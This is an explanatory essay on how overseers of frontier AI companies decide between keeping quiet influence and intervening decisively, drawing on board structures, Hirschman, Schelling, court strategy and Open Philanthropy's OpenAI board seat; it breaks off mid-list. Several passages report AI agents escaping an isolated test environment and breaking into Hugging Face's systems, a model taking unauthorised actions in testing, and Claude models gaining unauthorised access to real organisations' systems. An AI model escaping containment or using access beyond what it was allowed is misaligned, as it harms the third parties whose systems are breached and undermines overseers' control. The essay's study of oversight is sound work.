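# Keeping influence or intervening: how overseers of powerful AI companies choose

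## Who oversees AI companies, and the choice they face

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several kinds of oversight body are responsible for checking these companies without running them day to day: boards of directors, the nonprofits and trusts that choose some of the directors, safety committees, technical evaluators, regulators and state prosecutors. Much of their work is routine, but it becomes hard when an overseer thinks a company is about to take a serious risk and the company's leaders disagree.

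Suppose a director on a seven-member board learns, two weeks before a release, that in testing the new model took actions nobody had authorised, and she thinks the fixes are inadequate. She can speak to the chief executive privately, ask for another round of tests, and keep her seat whatever the answer. Or she can move that the board block the release, for which she needs three more votes. If she loses, the model ships anyway, and the colleagues who outvoted her may deny her another term. If she wins, the executives may try to get around the decision, or staff and investors may force the board to reverse it. But if she only raises her concerns privately, the model may ship with the flaw she saw, and the chief executive learns that she won't take her objections to the board.

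The director is invented, but the situation is close to real ones. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model had fallen short on what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI itself chose to wait, but an overseer has to decide what to do when a company chooses to go ahead.

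### Power and influence

Influence is the ability to change what an organisation decides, whether through formal power, trust, information or reputation. Formal power is what law, charter or contract entitles an oversight body to do, such as removing a director or blocking a release. Quiet influence works through advice, questions and negotiation, without invoking formal power against the leaders, as when a director takes the chief executive aside. A decisive intervention uses formal power against the leaders' wishes to change a major decision, as when directors win a vote to overrule the chief executive. It is usually a dismissal, stop order or lawsuit. An intervention holds if nobody reverses or evades it afterwards.

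An overseer can have formal power but little influence. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the trust had the right to fill four of seven board seats, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie, so the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to.

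Influence without formal power is at least as common. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), NPR attributed the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised. Researchers ordinarily have no right to hold back a product, but they know the model first-hand and managers need them. An outside evaluator whose tests a company trusts may be able to change a release date in the same way.

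Two further terms describe overseers who do not act. Forbearance is an overseer's choice not to use a power despite having grounds to use it. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. The two can look the same from outside. Suppose a safety committee blocks nothing for two years. Perhaps no release deserved blocking. The committee may have talked managers out of the worst ideas before a vote, or seen good grounds to act but saved its authority for something worse. Or its members may have come to see risk as the managers do. The public record would be the same in each case, and sometimes even the members might struggle to say which explanation is right.

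In *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on the governance of frontier AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a strict definition of control. Identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or constrain the action while stopping still matters, and they must answer for it if they fail to. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count. Nor does a power to stop that nobody has used or tested, which they call "a claim, not a fact". That is probably too strict as a measure of influence, since a power can deter without being used. But they accept a test under independent observation in place of real use, and they argue that the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything. No such count is available for most of the bodies below.

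### The kinds of overseer

A company's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive and can overrule management on major decisions. In most companies, directors focus mainly on shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's for-profit company, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic states in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed that October in order to sell shares to the public, that its directors must consider stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

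A public benefit corporation gives legal cover to a director who wants to delay a profitable release. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if that reduces near-term shareholder value. But directors must still decide how much weight to give each goal. Experts cited in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* observed that the company has wide latitude to decide what counts as a benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law therefore allows directors to put safety first, but also to disagree about whether a given release calls for it.

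Some boards answer to a body above them. OpenAI Group is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, chiefly through the foundation's right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Anthropic uses a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes how the company took the ordinary public benefit form and added a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect directors. The trustees hold these shares but have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the structure in the S-1, they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, but NDTV Profit points out that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Trustees who want to stop a release have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope the new ones agree.

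Even the trust's power over directors may be limited. Head Topics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors outright and nominates a seventh, possibly tie-breaking, director who needs the consent of the board's nominating committee. The founders are expected to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the same filing, adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. If that account of the seventh seat is right, the trust can't complete its majority without the consent of people it oversees.

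A board safety committee is a small group of directors with a narrower job than the full board. OpenAI restructured its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair and Altman no longer a member. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the committee went from making recommendations to overseeing launches, and that it can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Few if any overseers in the industry have a more direct way to stop a release. It is unclear whether the committee has ever used this power. The obvious candidate is the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither CBS News nor NPR mentions the committee in connection with it. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis,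 and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. Some are nonprofits, such as METR, and others are public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute. They generally see only what a company agrees to show them. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI promised to match it. This should help evaluators learn more, but because they could lose that access, they have to think harder before a public dispute with the company than evaluators who never had it.

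Regulators get their powers from statute, so a company cannot withdraw them if relations worsen. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. By the end of September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs, according to *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

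State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the American states, can investigate companies and sue them under state law. They also supervise charities, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Both have since taken action against OpenAI because its AI agents escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. On 16 November he sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees and controls it.

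The suit also shows that a formal power may not get its holder what he wants. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoena, which is compulsory, with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The lawsuit is at an early stage, and both accounts are the parties' own claims. Bonta cannot impose the remedy himself, so he has asked a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits from them.

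Delaware has not gone as far. Its Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states seeking information about the hack, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

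### What each body can do alone

The table covers seven bodies as they stood in late 2026. Its last column reflects only public information, so "none known" does not rule out private use.

| Body | Can do alone | Can only ask for | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors | Particular decisions by those directors | No removal against the leaders' wishes known since the 2025 restructuring |
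| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay a model's release on safety grounds | A change of chief executive or of company strategy | None known |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most of the directors it is entitled to choose; one seat reportedly needs a board committee's consent | Dismissal of the chief executive; a delayed release; a change of strategy | Has elected directors; no removal known |
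| European Commission | Demand information, fine a company, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | Commitments that go beyond EU law | No fine or withdrawal of a frontier model known; enforcement powers date from August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Assess the models it can reach and publish findings | Access to unreleased models; fixes; delays | Tests models by agreement; has no power to block a release |
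| Attorney General of California | Investigate, serve subpoenas, file suit | Court orders to change practices or give up profits | Yes: subpoena announced 1 October 2026; suit filed 16 November |
| Attorney General of Delaware | Investigate, serve subpoenas, file suit | Court orders against the company | Yes: subpoena reported 2 November 2026; no suit known |

The bodies that could act fastest, by delaying a release or replacing directors, are not publicly known to have used those powers against a company's leaders. The two attorneys general have used their powers, but after the harm had occurred, and they still depend on judges for a remedy and on OpenAI for much of the evidence. Whether this is worrying or a sensible division of labour depends on what an overseer ought to do with its powers, and there are four main views on that question.

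The first view is that overseers should keep their influence by staying on working terms with the company's leaders, steering them through advice and questions, and avoiding a confrontation that could end the relationship. The opposing view is that they should use their formal power decisively once the risk is serious enough, because power held back for too long may become useless. A third view is that they should escalate in steps, starting with persuasion and taking stronger measures only if the company does not respond. The last view is that a written condition should be set in advance that obliges the overseer or the company to take a stated action when it is met, so that acting does not depend on anyone's courage at the time.

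## The case for keeping influence

An overseer may prefer quiet influence because she thinks she will reduce the danger more by staying on good terms with the company, even if she takes the risk as seriously as anyone and is sure that the chief executive is wrong. Overseers depend on information that people share only with someone they trust, and many small corrections can achieve more than one large one. She also thinks confrontation is riskier than it seems, because she may be able to use her strongest powers only once and whoever replaces her may care less about safety.

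### What good relations provide

Somebody had to tell the director in the earlier example that the new model had taken unauthorised actions. Directors have a legal right to see company records, but they need to know what to ask for, and early warnings are often vague. An engineer may suspect that a test was too easy, or a manager may think the schedule left no time for a second round of testing. People take worries like these to someone they expect to handle them with care. The chief executive also has to choose how much to tell the board, since telling it more improves its advice but gives it more grounds to overrule him. Outside evaluators depend even more on goodwill, because bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute see unreleased models only by agreement. Compulsion can be a poor substitute for goodwill, as Bonta's complaint about OpenAI's answer to his subpoena suggests.

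But executives have the most reason to hide the facts that would justify stopping a project, so a director they trust could feel well informed without hearing about the problem that matters. Staff may also hesitate to report a manager to a director who gets on well with him. A defender of quiet influence can reply that the director should also earn the trust of safety researchers, so that no single person decides what she hears. That is a good answer, but the researchers will stop coming to her if nothing ever happens as a result. The need for information is therefore a stronger reason for building relationships than for never using a power.

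Small corrections matter because a company makes far more decisions than any board could fight over. A member of a safety committee might ask for a longer test, or for tighter limits on what a model can reach while staff are testing it. Such changes require little from the company, so its leaders often agree. A patient member might also improve, without a vote, the design of a test environment like the one OpenAI's agents escaped before the Hugging Face attack. If she changes one decision in five, she will have changed ten after fifty decisions, compared with none for a director who forces a single showdown and loses.

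The sum is misleading if the leaders agree only to changes that require them to give up little. Ten minor fixes do not make up for one release that should not have happened, and an overseer who counts her successes may not notice that she has never won on anything the company cared about. Defenders can rightly point out that disasters often have small causes, but minor fixes prevent disasters only if she happens to correct the right causes. A record of her results would make this easier to judge. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, and the count would be more useful if it also showed how much the company gave up with each change.

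### What a confrontation can cost

It makes sense for an overseer to save drastic powers, such as dismissing a chief executive or blocking a major release, for the worst case, because the people she acts against can respond. Managers can appeal to staff and investors, and shareholders or fellow directors may be able to replace her. If she fails, she may lose her seat and be unable to try again, as happened to most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Even if she succeeds, the remaining leaders know what she is willing to do and can prepare for the next time by finding allies on the board or keeping awkward matters away from it.

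One use may be enough, however, if the overseer chooses the right moment, and a power she can use only once is useless if she never finds that moment. Her power also may not weaken with use. An intervention that isn't reversed could make the next one easier, because the company's leaders have seen that the board will act and that staff and investors will accept it. The best reply in defense of keeping influence is that this depends on the intervention succeeding, and an overseer who has never tested her support can't be sure that it would.

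An overseer who loses their seat after a failed intervention is also unlikely to be replaced by another critic, because the winners usually have a say in choosing the successor. But almost anyone in office can use this argument to justify staying, whatever they do with the post. A conscientious overseer who never uses their powers differs from a careless successor only in the questions they ask and the advice they give. The argument is most convincing where a single vote could decide a later case. On a board as evenly split as Anthropic's was in October 2026, losing one safety-minded director could matter a great deal.

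### Exit, voice and loyalty

The classic account of this choice is the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which describes what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can try to change things from within, which he called voice. Roger Lowenstein (2025) illustrates the difference with an overcooked hamburger. If you complain to the waitress, she knows what is wrong, though she may ignore you. If you never come back, the restaurant loses your money but may not find out why.

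Lowenstein also points out an asymmetry that favours keeping influence. Someone who exits can't use voice later, but someone who uses voice can use it again or exit afterwards. However, Hirschman also counted appealing to a higher authority to replace the management as voice, so a director uses voice when she votes to dismiss the chief executive as well as when she speaks to him privately. The theory is therefore a reason for her not to resign too soon, but not a reason to keep quiet while she stays.

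Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment to an organisation that keeps people from leaving, at least for a time. Loyal members stay because they hope things will improve, think they can help, and would feel the loss if they left. This can be useful because, where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses critics who might have helped it recover. Loyalty keeps them there long enough to try voice. In *Listen Closely*, Adelman interprets General James Mattis's career in these terms. Mattis served for two years as Donald Trump's defence secretary despite profound disagreements over foreign policy, then resigned.

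Voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit. If managers know that a critic will never leave, they can listen politely and change nothing. Loyalty works best when it makes leaving painful but still possible. The same is true of formal power. A chief executive has more reason to take a director's advice if he thinks she might otherwise vote against him. An overseer who has ruled out both resignation and a hostile vote has only persuasion left. Quiet influence therefore depends partly on measures the overseer hopes not to take, and she has to keep them believable without using them.

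### Resigning in public

An overseer who can't win a vote and no longer thinks private advice will work can still resign and say why. Unlike a motion to block a release, this needs no allies and nobody can reverse it. But she loses her seat, her access and any future vote, and duties of confidentiality may stop her from describing the problem in enough detail for outsiders to judge it.

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of what to expect when overseers leave. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010), in *The dark side of outside directors*, argued that outside directors, who are not part of the management, have selfish reasons to leave when they expect bad news, because leaving early protects their reputation and spares them extra work. In a later version of the study, *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), they found that after surprise departures,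 firms had worse stock and operating performance, were more likely to restate their earnings and face shareholder lawsuits, and made worse acquisitions. Share prices fell when the departures became public.

These results could mean that losing a director harms a company, or that directors leave when they see harm coming. To separate the two, the economists looked at directors who had died, since they had not left because they expected trouble. Gocek (2017), in a digest of the paper for investment professionals, reports that the evidence favoured the view that directors leave because they anticipate trouble, not that their leaving causes it.

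A surprise resignation is thus a real warning to outsiders. There is less reason to think it solves the problem, since on average these companies later did worse. The study covers surprise departures in general, not just resignations in protest, and it measures financial trouble, so it can't show whether a director who quits over safety would make a model safer. It does suggest that the threat of resigning gives directors some leverage, because investors treat an unexpected departure as bad news and executives want to avoid one. That leverage is probably weaker at a company without publicly traded shares, where a departure can't lower a share price, although staff and regulators might still take notice.

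### How courts choose their fights

Judges also have to decide when to confront people more powerful than themselves. A court has no army and depends on the government to carry out its rulings. On one theory, new courts build authority by avoiding fights they would lose, and the usual American example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). In his last days as president, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but Thomas Jefferson's new administration refused to deliver the commission. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order James Madison, the secretary of state, to hand it over, and Madison would probably have ignored such an order. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Marbury was entitled to his commission, but that the Court could not issue the order because the statute allowing it to conflicted with the Constitution. Jefferson's side won the case and had nothing to disobey.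 The Court had asserted its power to strike down acts of Congress, though it did not strike down another until 1857.

In *The Role of Constitutional Courts*, Epstein, Knight and Shvetsova (2001) turned this idea into a model. A court decides whether to take a case and how to rule. The president and the chambers of parliament then decide whether to accept the ruling or attack the court, for instance by ignoring or overriding the ruling. Each has a preferred policy and a "tolerance interval" around it, the range of rulings they don't dislike enough to fight. The interval is wider when the issue matters less to them, when the court's past rulings in the area have been clear and united, when the public agrees with the ruling, and when the public has confidence in the court.

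In the simplest case, policies are points on a line. An actor whose preferred point is *x* and whose tolerance is *t* will attack a ruling *d* if |*d* − *x*| > *t*. If the president prefers 2, parliament prefers 8, and each tolerates a distance of 2, the president accepts anything from 0 to 4 and parliament anything from 6 to 10. At least one of them will attack any ruling, so the court should stay out of the dispute. If both tolerances grow to 3.5, the intervals overlap between 4.5 and 5.5, and a court that prefers 5 can rule as it likes. Epstein and colleagues add that the intervals lengthen as a court gains legitimacy by repeatedly making decisions that others accept, and shrink when it repeatedly rules outside them.

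The same reasoning could apply to a board's demand for a delay. If the chief executive will accept three weeks and the investors will accept four, a director who wants eight should ask for three and hope to be able to ask for more next time. This is sensible if three weeks will remove most of the risk. If the fixes take eight weeks, she has protected her standing but let the company release an unsafe model.

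Epstein and colleagues tested the model on the Russian Constitutional Court, which dates from 1991. In its first decision, the court struck down a decree by President Boris Yeltsin that merged the police with the security services. Yeltsin complied after the court's chair, Valerii Zor'kin, coaxed him. In March 1992 the government of Tatarstan ignored a ruling against its referendum. Zor'kin soon clashed publicly with Yeltsin over the president's powers. When Yeltsin dismissed parliament on 21 September 1993, the court met the same day and found grounds to remove him from office. Yeltsin suspended the court on 7 October.

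Of the court's 29 decisions in 1992 and 1993, 18 concerned the division of power between president and parliament or between Moscow and the regions. The other 11 concerned individual rights, the only one of these areas where Epstein and colleagues estimate that a ruling could have satisfied everyone. A new law then ended life tenure for newly appointed judges and stopped the court from taking up cases on its own initiative. When the court began work again in 1995, it was much more careful. Over the next two years it decided 34 cases, 24 about individual rights and only four about the powers of president and parliament. By 1998 Yeltsin was saying that he had to comply with a ruling he disliked because the court had decided.

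This fits the theory, but it covers only one country, and Epstein and colleagues estimated the tolerance intervals largely from speeches, press reports and expert opinion, after the outcome was known. The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most to a patient overseer, that restraint builds authority to use later. Only 10% of Russians said in January 1993 that they generally trusted the court, compared with 23% for the president, and similar surveys later in the decade showed little change. Disputes with the regions became safer largely because a new constitution had settled the main questions. Trochev (2008), who studied the court under both Yeltsin and Putin, argues that courts that depend on their reputation flourish only if a capable state supports them, which would make the court's own caution less important.

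The first court also had some success. Its early ruling against Yeltsin impressed newspapers across the political spectrum because it showed that he did not control the judges. This is some evidence that a court can build authority through confrontation if it wins. Riddle's *Russia's Lost Guardian* presents the court of 1991 to 1998, confrontations included, as an example of reform that worked. The second court's caution limited how much it constrained Yeltsin. When members of parliament challenged the decrees that had begun the war in Chechnya, it avoided some of the issues and found mostly for him. In 1998 it ruled that he could not run for a third term, but he had already said that he did not plan to.

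A company board differs from a court in ways that mostly weaken the case for waiting:

- Courts publish their reasons. Marshall could let Jefferson's side win and still leave later judges a principle to rely on, but a director's private advice sets no precedent and earns her no public support.
- A court expects to last for generations, so it can leave a hard question for later. A board may have two weeks before a release, and some of the harm may be permanent.
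- The Russian judges could choose among thousands of petitions. A safety committee has to deal with whatever release comes next, and if it declines to decide, the release goes ahead.
- A board's formal powers take effect at once under company law, whereas a court needs officials to obey. Staff and investors may still force a reversal, but a board that has their support has less reason to wait than a young court does.

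### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set out to buy influence over OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old, by recommending a grant of $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

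Open Philanthropy thought that a few leading research laboratories would strongly influence whether people took AI safety seriously, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best examples. It expected that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would make it easier to respond to events. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for more analysis of future policy problems and for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

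Critics pointed out early on that a company could also influence its overseer. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety project was more valuable to OpenAI than money. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy planned to judge success by whether the partnership had produced concrete differences in OpenAI's activities "and/or changes in our thinking". This did little to answer the worry about OpenAI's influence, because a change in Open Philanthropy's thinking might mean that it had learned something or that it had come to see things as OpenAI did.

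By early 2018 Karnofsky was one of four directors OpenAI named in an announcement about its funders, so he could vote on decisions as well as give his views. He left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

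The people behind the grant have said little about what it achieved. Karnofsky later told Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse by speeding up AI, and agreed that faster progress, other things being equal, leaves less time to prepare. In an online discussion, Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, drew on his experience on the board of another AI laboratory, Vicarious, to argue that investors would back such a company if they liked its story and saw modest progress. If so, OpenAI could probably have found the money elsewhere. Moskovitz also appears to have written in that discussion that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that a single director's effect on a board is hard to establish. Another participant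 recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing.

The grant bought a vote and regular access for several years, but outsiders cannot say which decisions would have gone differently without it. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, and he may have improved the plan, failed to stop something worse, or agreed with it. Those who think the grant was worthwhile and those who think it was a mistake are both guessing what would have happened without it.

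It is also hard to say where the relationship between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI ended. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was then engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario Amodei went on to run Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano joined the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit in September 2026, as well as the nonprofit's safety and security committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he may well have got the seat without the grant. Close ties like these can give an overseer information that a subpoena would not, but can also make it harder for the overseer to vote against a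 friend.

### When to stop waiting

Open Philanthropy's published case describes visits, advocacy and useful contacts, but no situation in which Karnofsky would vote against OpenAI's leaders. The omission is understandable at the start of a partnership, but it shows the main difficulty with keeping influence, which is that an overseer can nearly always find a reason to wait. At first she lacks the standing to win a fight, and once she has it, she doesn't want to lose it. She can also conclude that she needs more influence if the leaders ignore her, or that quiet methods are working if they listen.

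Hirschman observed that as US policy in Vietnam got worse, officials who opposed the war but stayed in the government felt more strongly that they had to stay to prevent something worse still. Each decision to wait may have been reasonable, but as a result they never reached the point of leaving. An overseer of an AI company has a further reason to worry about this if her influence fades while she waits.

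To avoid it, she needs to say in advance what she is saving her influence for. The director in the earlier example might write down that she will move to block the release if testers still report unauthorised actions a week before it and the chief executive refuses another round of tests. She could give the note to a colleague who would hold her to it. The note need not cover every case, but without something like it, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she is being patient or has been captured. Leaders who learn of her limit may go right up to it. She can keep it to herself, but then nobody else will know if she fails to act on it.

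## The case for acting decisively

A director who has written down her limit still has to act when the company crosses it. People who favour decisive intervention expect her to find a reason not to. They agree that she should talk to the chief executive first. But once the danger is serious and talking has failed, they think she should use her power even if she loses her seat.

Their basic argument is that influence, such as a board seat or the chief executive's trust, makes nobody safer until it changes a decision. Suppose the director expects three serious disputes during her term and would give way in each one to keep her standing for the next. Her influence would then achieve nothing in the cases that mattered most, and she would have done better to fight the first, even though she might lose.

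The best objection is that a failed attempt can be worse than none, because it can leave the least careful people in charge. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their seats, and the business school IMD noted that all three had a record of concern about AI's possible harms. This risk matters more when a director is less likely to succeed. If her motion to block a release has a one in four chance of passing, it is worth making only if the harm it would prevent is more than three times as bad as the harm that would follow from losing her seat. But losing the seat does little harm if she would always have given way, so the objection is strong only for a director who would act in a later case.

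### Credible threats

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why some threats work and others don't. Someone who makes a threat commits herself to act if the other side refuses her demand, even though she would rather not. The director doesn't want to block a release, since she would lose friends and perhaps her seat. The chief executive knows this, so he will believe her threat only if he thinks she would lose even more by backing down.

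Schelling's solution was for people to make it harder for themselves to back down. The director could tell the whole board, in a meeting with minutes, exactly what she will do if the next tests go badly. If she then does nothing, everyone will know. If the threat works, she loses little, because she never has to carry it out.

A small example shows the risk of bluffing. Suppose the director threatens to block a release and has the votes to do it, and a block would delay the company by ten weeks. The chief executive thinks she is equally likely to be firm or timid. A firm director carries out nine threats in ten and a timid one carries out one in ten, so he puts the chance of a block at 50%. To avoid that risk, he would accept a delay of up to five weeks.

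1. She demands six weeks. He refuses and she does nothing. A timid director is nine times as likely as a firm one to back down, so he now puts the chance that she is firm at 10%, and the chance that she will carry out her next threat at 18%.
2. She demands three weeks, which he would have granted at the start. Now he will give at most 1.8 weeks. He refuses, she again does nothing, and he lowers the chance that she will act to about 11%.
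3. She needs two weeks for an essential fix, and this time she means it. He will give only 1.1 weeks, so he refuses. She blocks the release and the company loses ten weeks.

Both of them would have preferred the two-week delay. By bluffing twice she lost the ability to get it without a fight.

The example assumes that the chief executive judges the director by her record, but people may not judge threats that way. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press argued that leaders in military crises look mainly at an adversary's present power and interests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over West Berlin and let them pass, yet Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously. A chief executive might likewise care more about whether the director has four votes today than about what she did last year. But board members meet often and get to know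 one another, so her record probably matters more on a board than it would between governments.

She also loses credibility if she carries out a threat to block a release and the extra tests find no fault. Her colleagues will be slower to support her next time. The same may happen when she is right. If the company uses the delay to fix a real flaw, the model ships without trouble and the executives can claim that it would have been fine anyway. She can protect herself a little by writing down before the tests what she expects them to find.

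### Harm that cannot be undone

Waiting makes sense if the overseer can correct a mistake later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people can control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. The clearest case in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that anyone needs to run the model. Once others have copied the weights, the company can't recall them. An overseer who puts off intervening loses the chance to prevent this if the company publishes the weights while she waits.

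The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general argument in 1974, in a paper about developing natural land. When one choice is permanent and people expect to learn more, keeping the other choice open has extra value. Suppose a release brings a benefit of 30 units, with a one in ten chance of a flaw that does permanent harm of 200 units. Releasing now is worth 30 − 0.1 × 200 = 10 on average. Now suppose a month's delay loses 5 units, but tests during that month would be certain to reveal any flaw. The company could then release the model only if it was sound, which is worth 0.9 × 30 − 5 = 22 on average.

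If the company could instead withdraw a flawed model quickly, for a net loss of 20, releasing at once would be worth 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 20 = 25, and delaying would be a mistake. Delaying is also a mistake if the harm is permanent but the tests are poor. If the tests would catch only one flaw in five, delaying is worth 8.4, compared with 10 for releasing at once. Irreversible harm is a good reason to stop a release when someone has a plan for what to learn in the meantime. Without a plan, the company bears the loss from the delay and may still release the same flaw a month later.

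If a competitor is about to release a similar model with a similar flaw, stopping one company prevents little of the harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work while the world is no safer. This is a serious objection to slowing down in general, but it is weaker when the problem is a specific fault. OpenAI did not need its competitors' agreement to secure the test environment that its agents escaped in July 2026. Other companies had similar faults, however. Anthropic then checked about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Stopping OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but not the incidents involving Claude.

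### Less time to wait

Waiting is riskier when progress is fast. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Suppose an overseer needs two months to understand a warning and another month to persuade her colleagues. If the company releases a major model every six months, she has time to act before the next release. If it releases one every three months, the next model is ready by the time she has persuaded them.

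To make this visible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it took to build a new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't treat any ratio of the two as safe, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. They also want each laboratory to publish in advance the checks it must complete before taking the next major step.

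However, the speed of AI development is a mixed argument for decisive action. An overseer in a hurry is more likely to misread the evidence and raise a false alarm, and if she blocks one model, its successor may arrive within months. Both problems favour pausing briefly to complete a specific check over dismissing the chief executive, which could occupy the board for longer than the danger lasts.

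An overseer deciding whether to wait also has a personal interest in waiting. If she acts, she may lose her seat within days. If she waits, any harm will come later and fall mostly on other people, and nobody may ever connect it with her silence. She is therefore a poor judge of whether her seat is worth keeping. A director who is about to leave anyway may have the opposite bias, because she may enjoy being admired for a brave stand. In either case, she could ask someone with no seat to lose what they would do. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a more formal check for the outside supervisors they propose, whose decisions not to act would be recorded for others to review.

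### What the law requires of directors

Delaware law governs the boards of both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, and it leaves directors a great deal of freedom to decide when to act. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to overcome that presumption before a judge will ask whether the decision was wise. The rule protects decisions to block a release as much as decisions to ship it, but directors can lose that protection by being careless. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court withheld it from directors who had approved the sale of their company after two hours' consideration.

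Directors must also monitor the company. This duty takes its name from Caremark, a health care company whose shareholders sued its directors for lacking controls that might have stopped employees from committing crimes. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on the case in 1996. Under the test that later courts adopted, directors breach the duty in either of two ways:

- They utterly fail to set up any system for reporting risks to the board.
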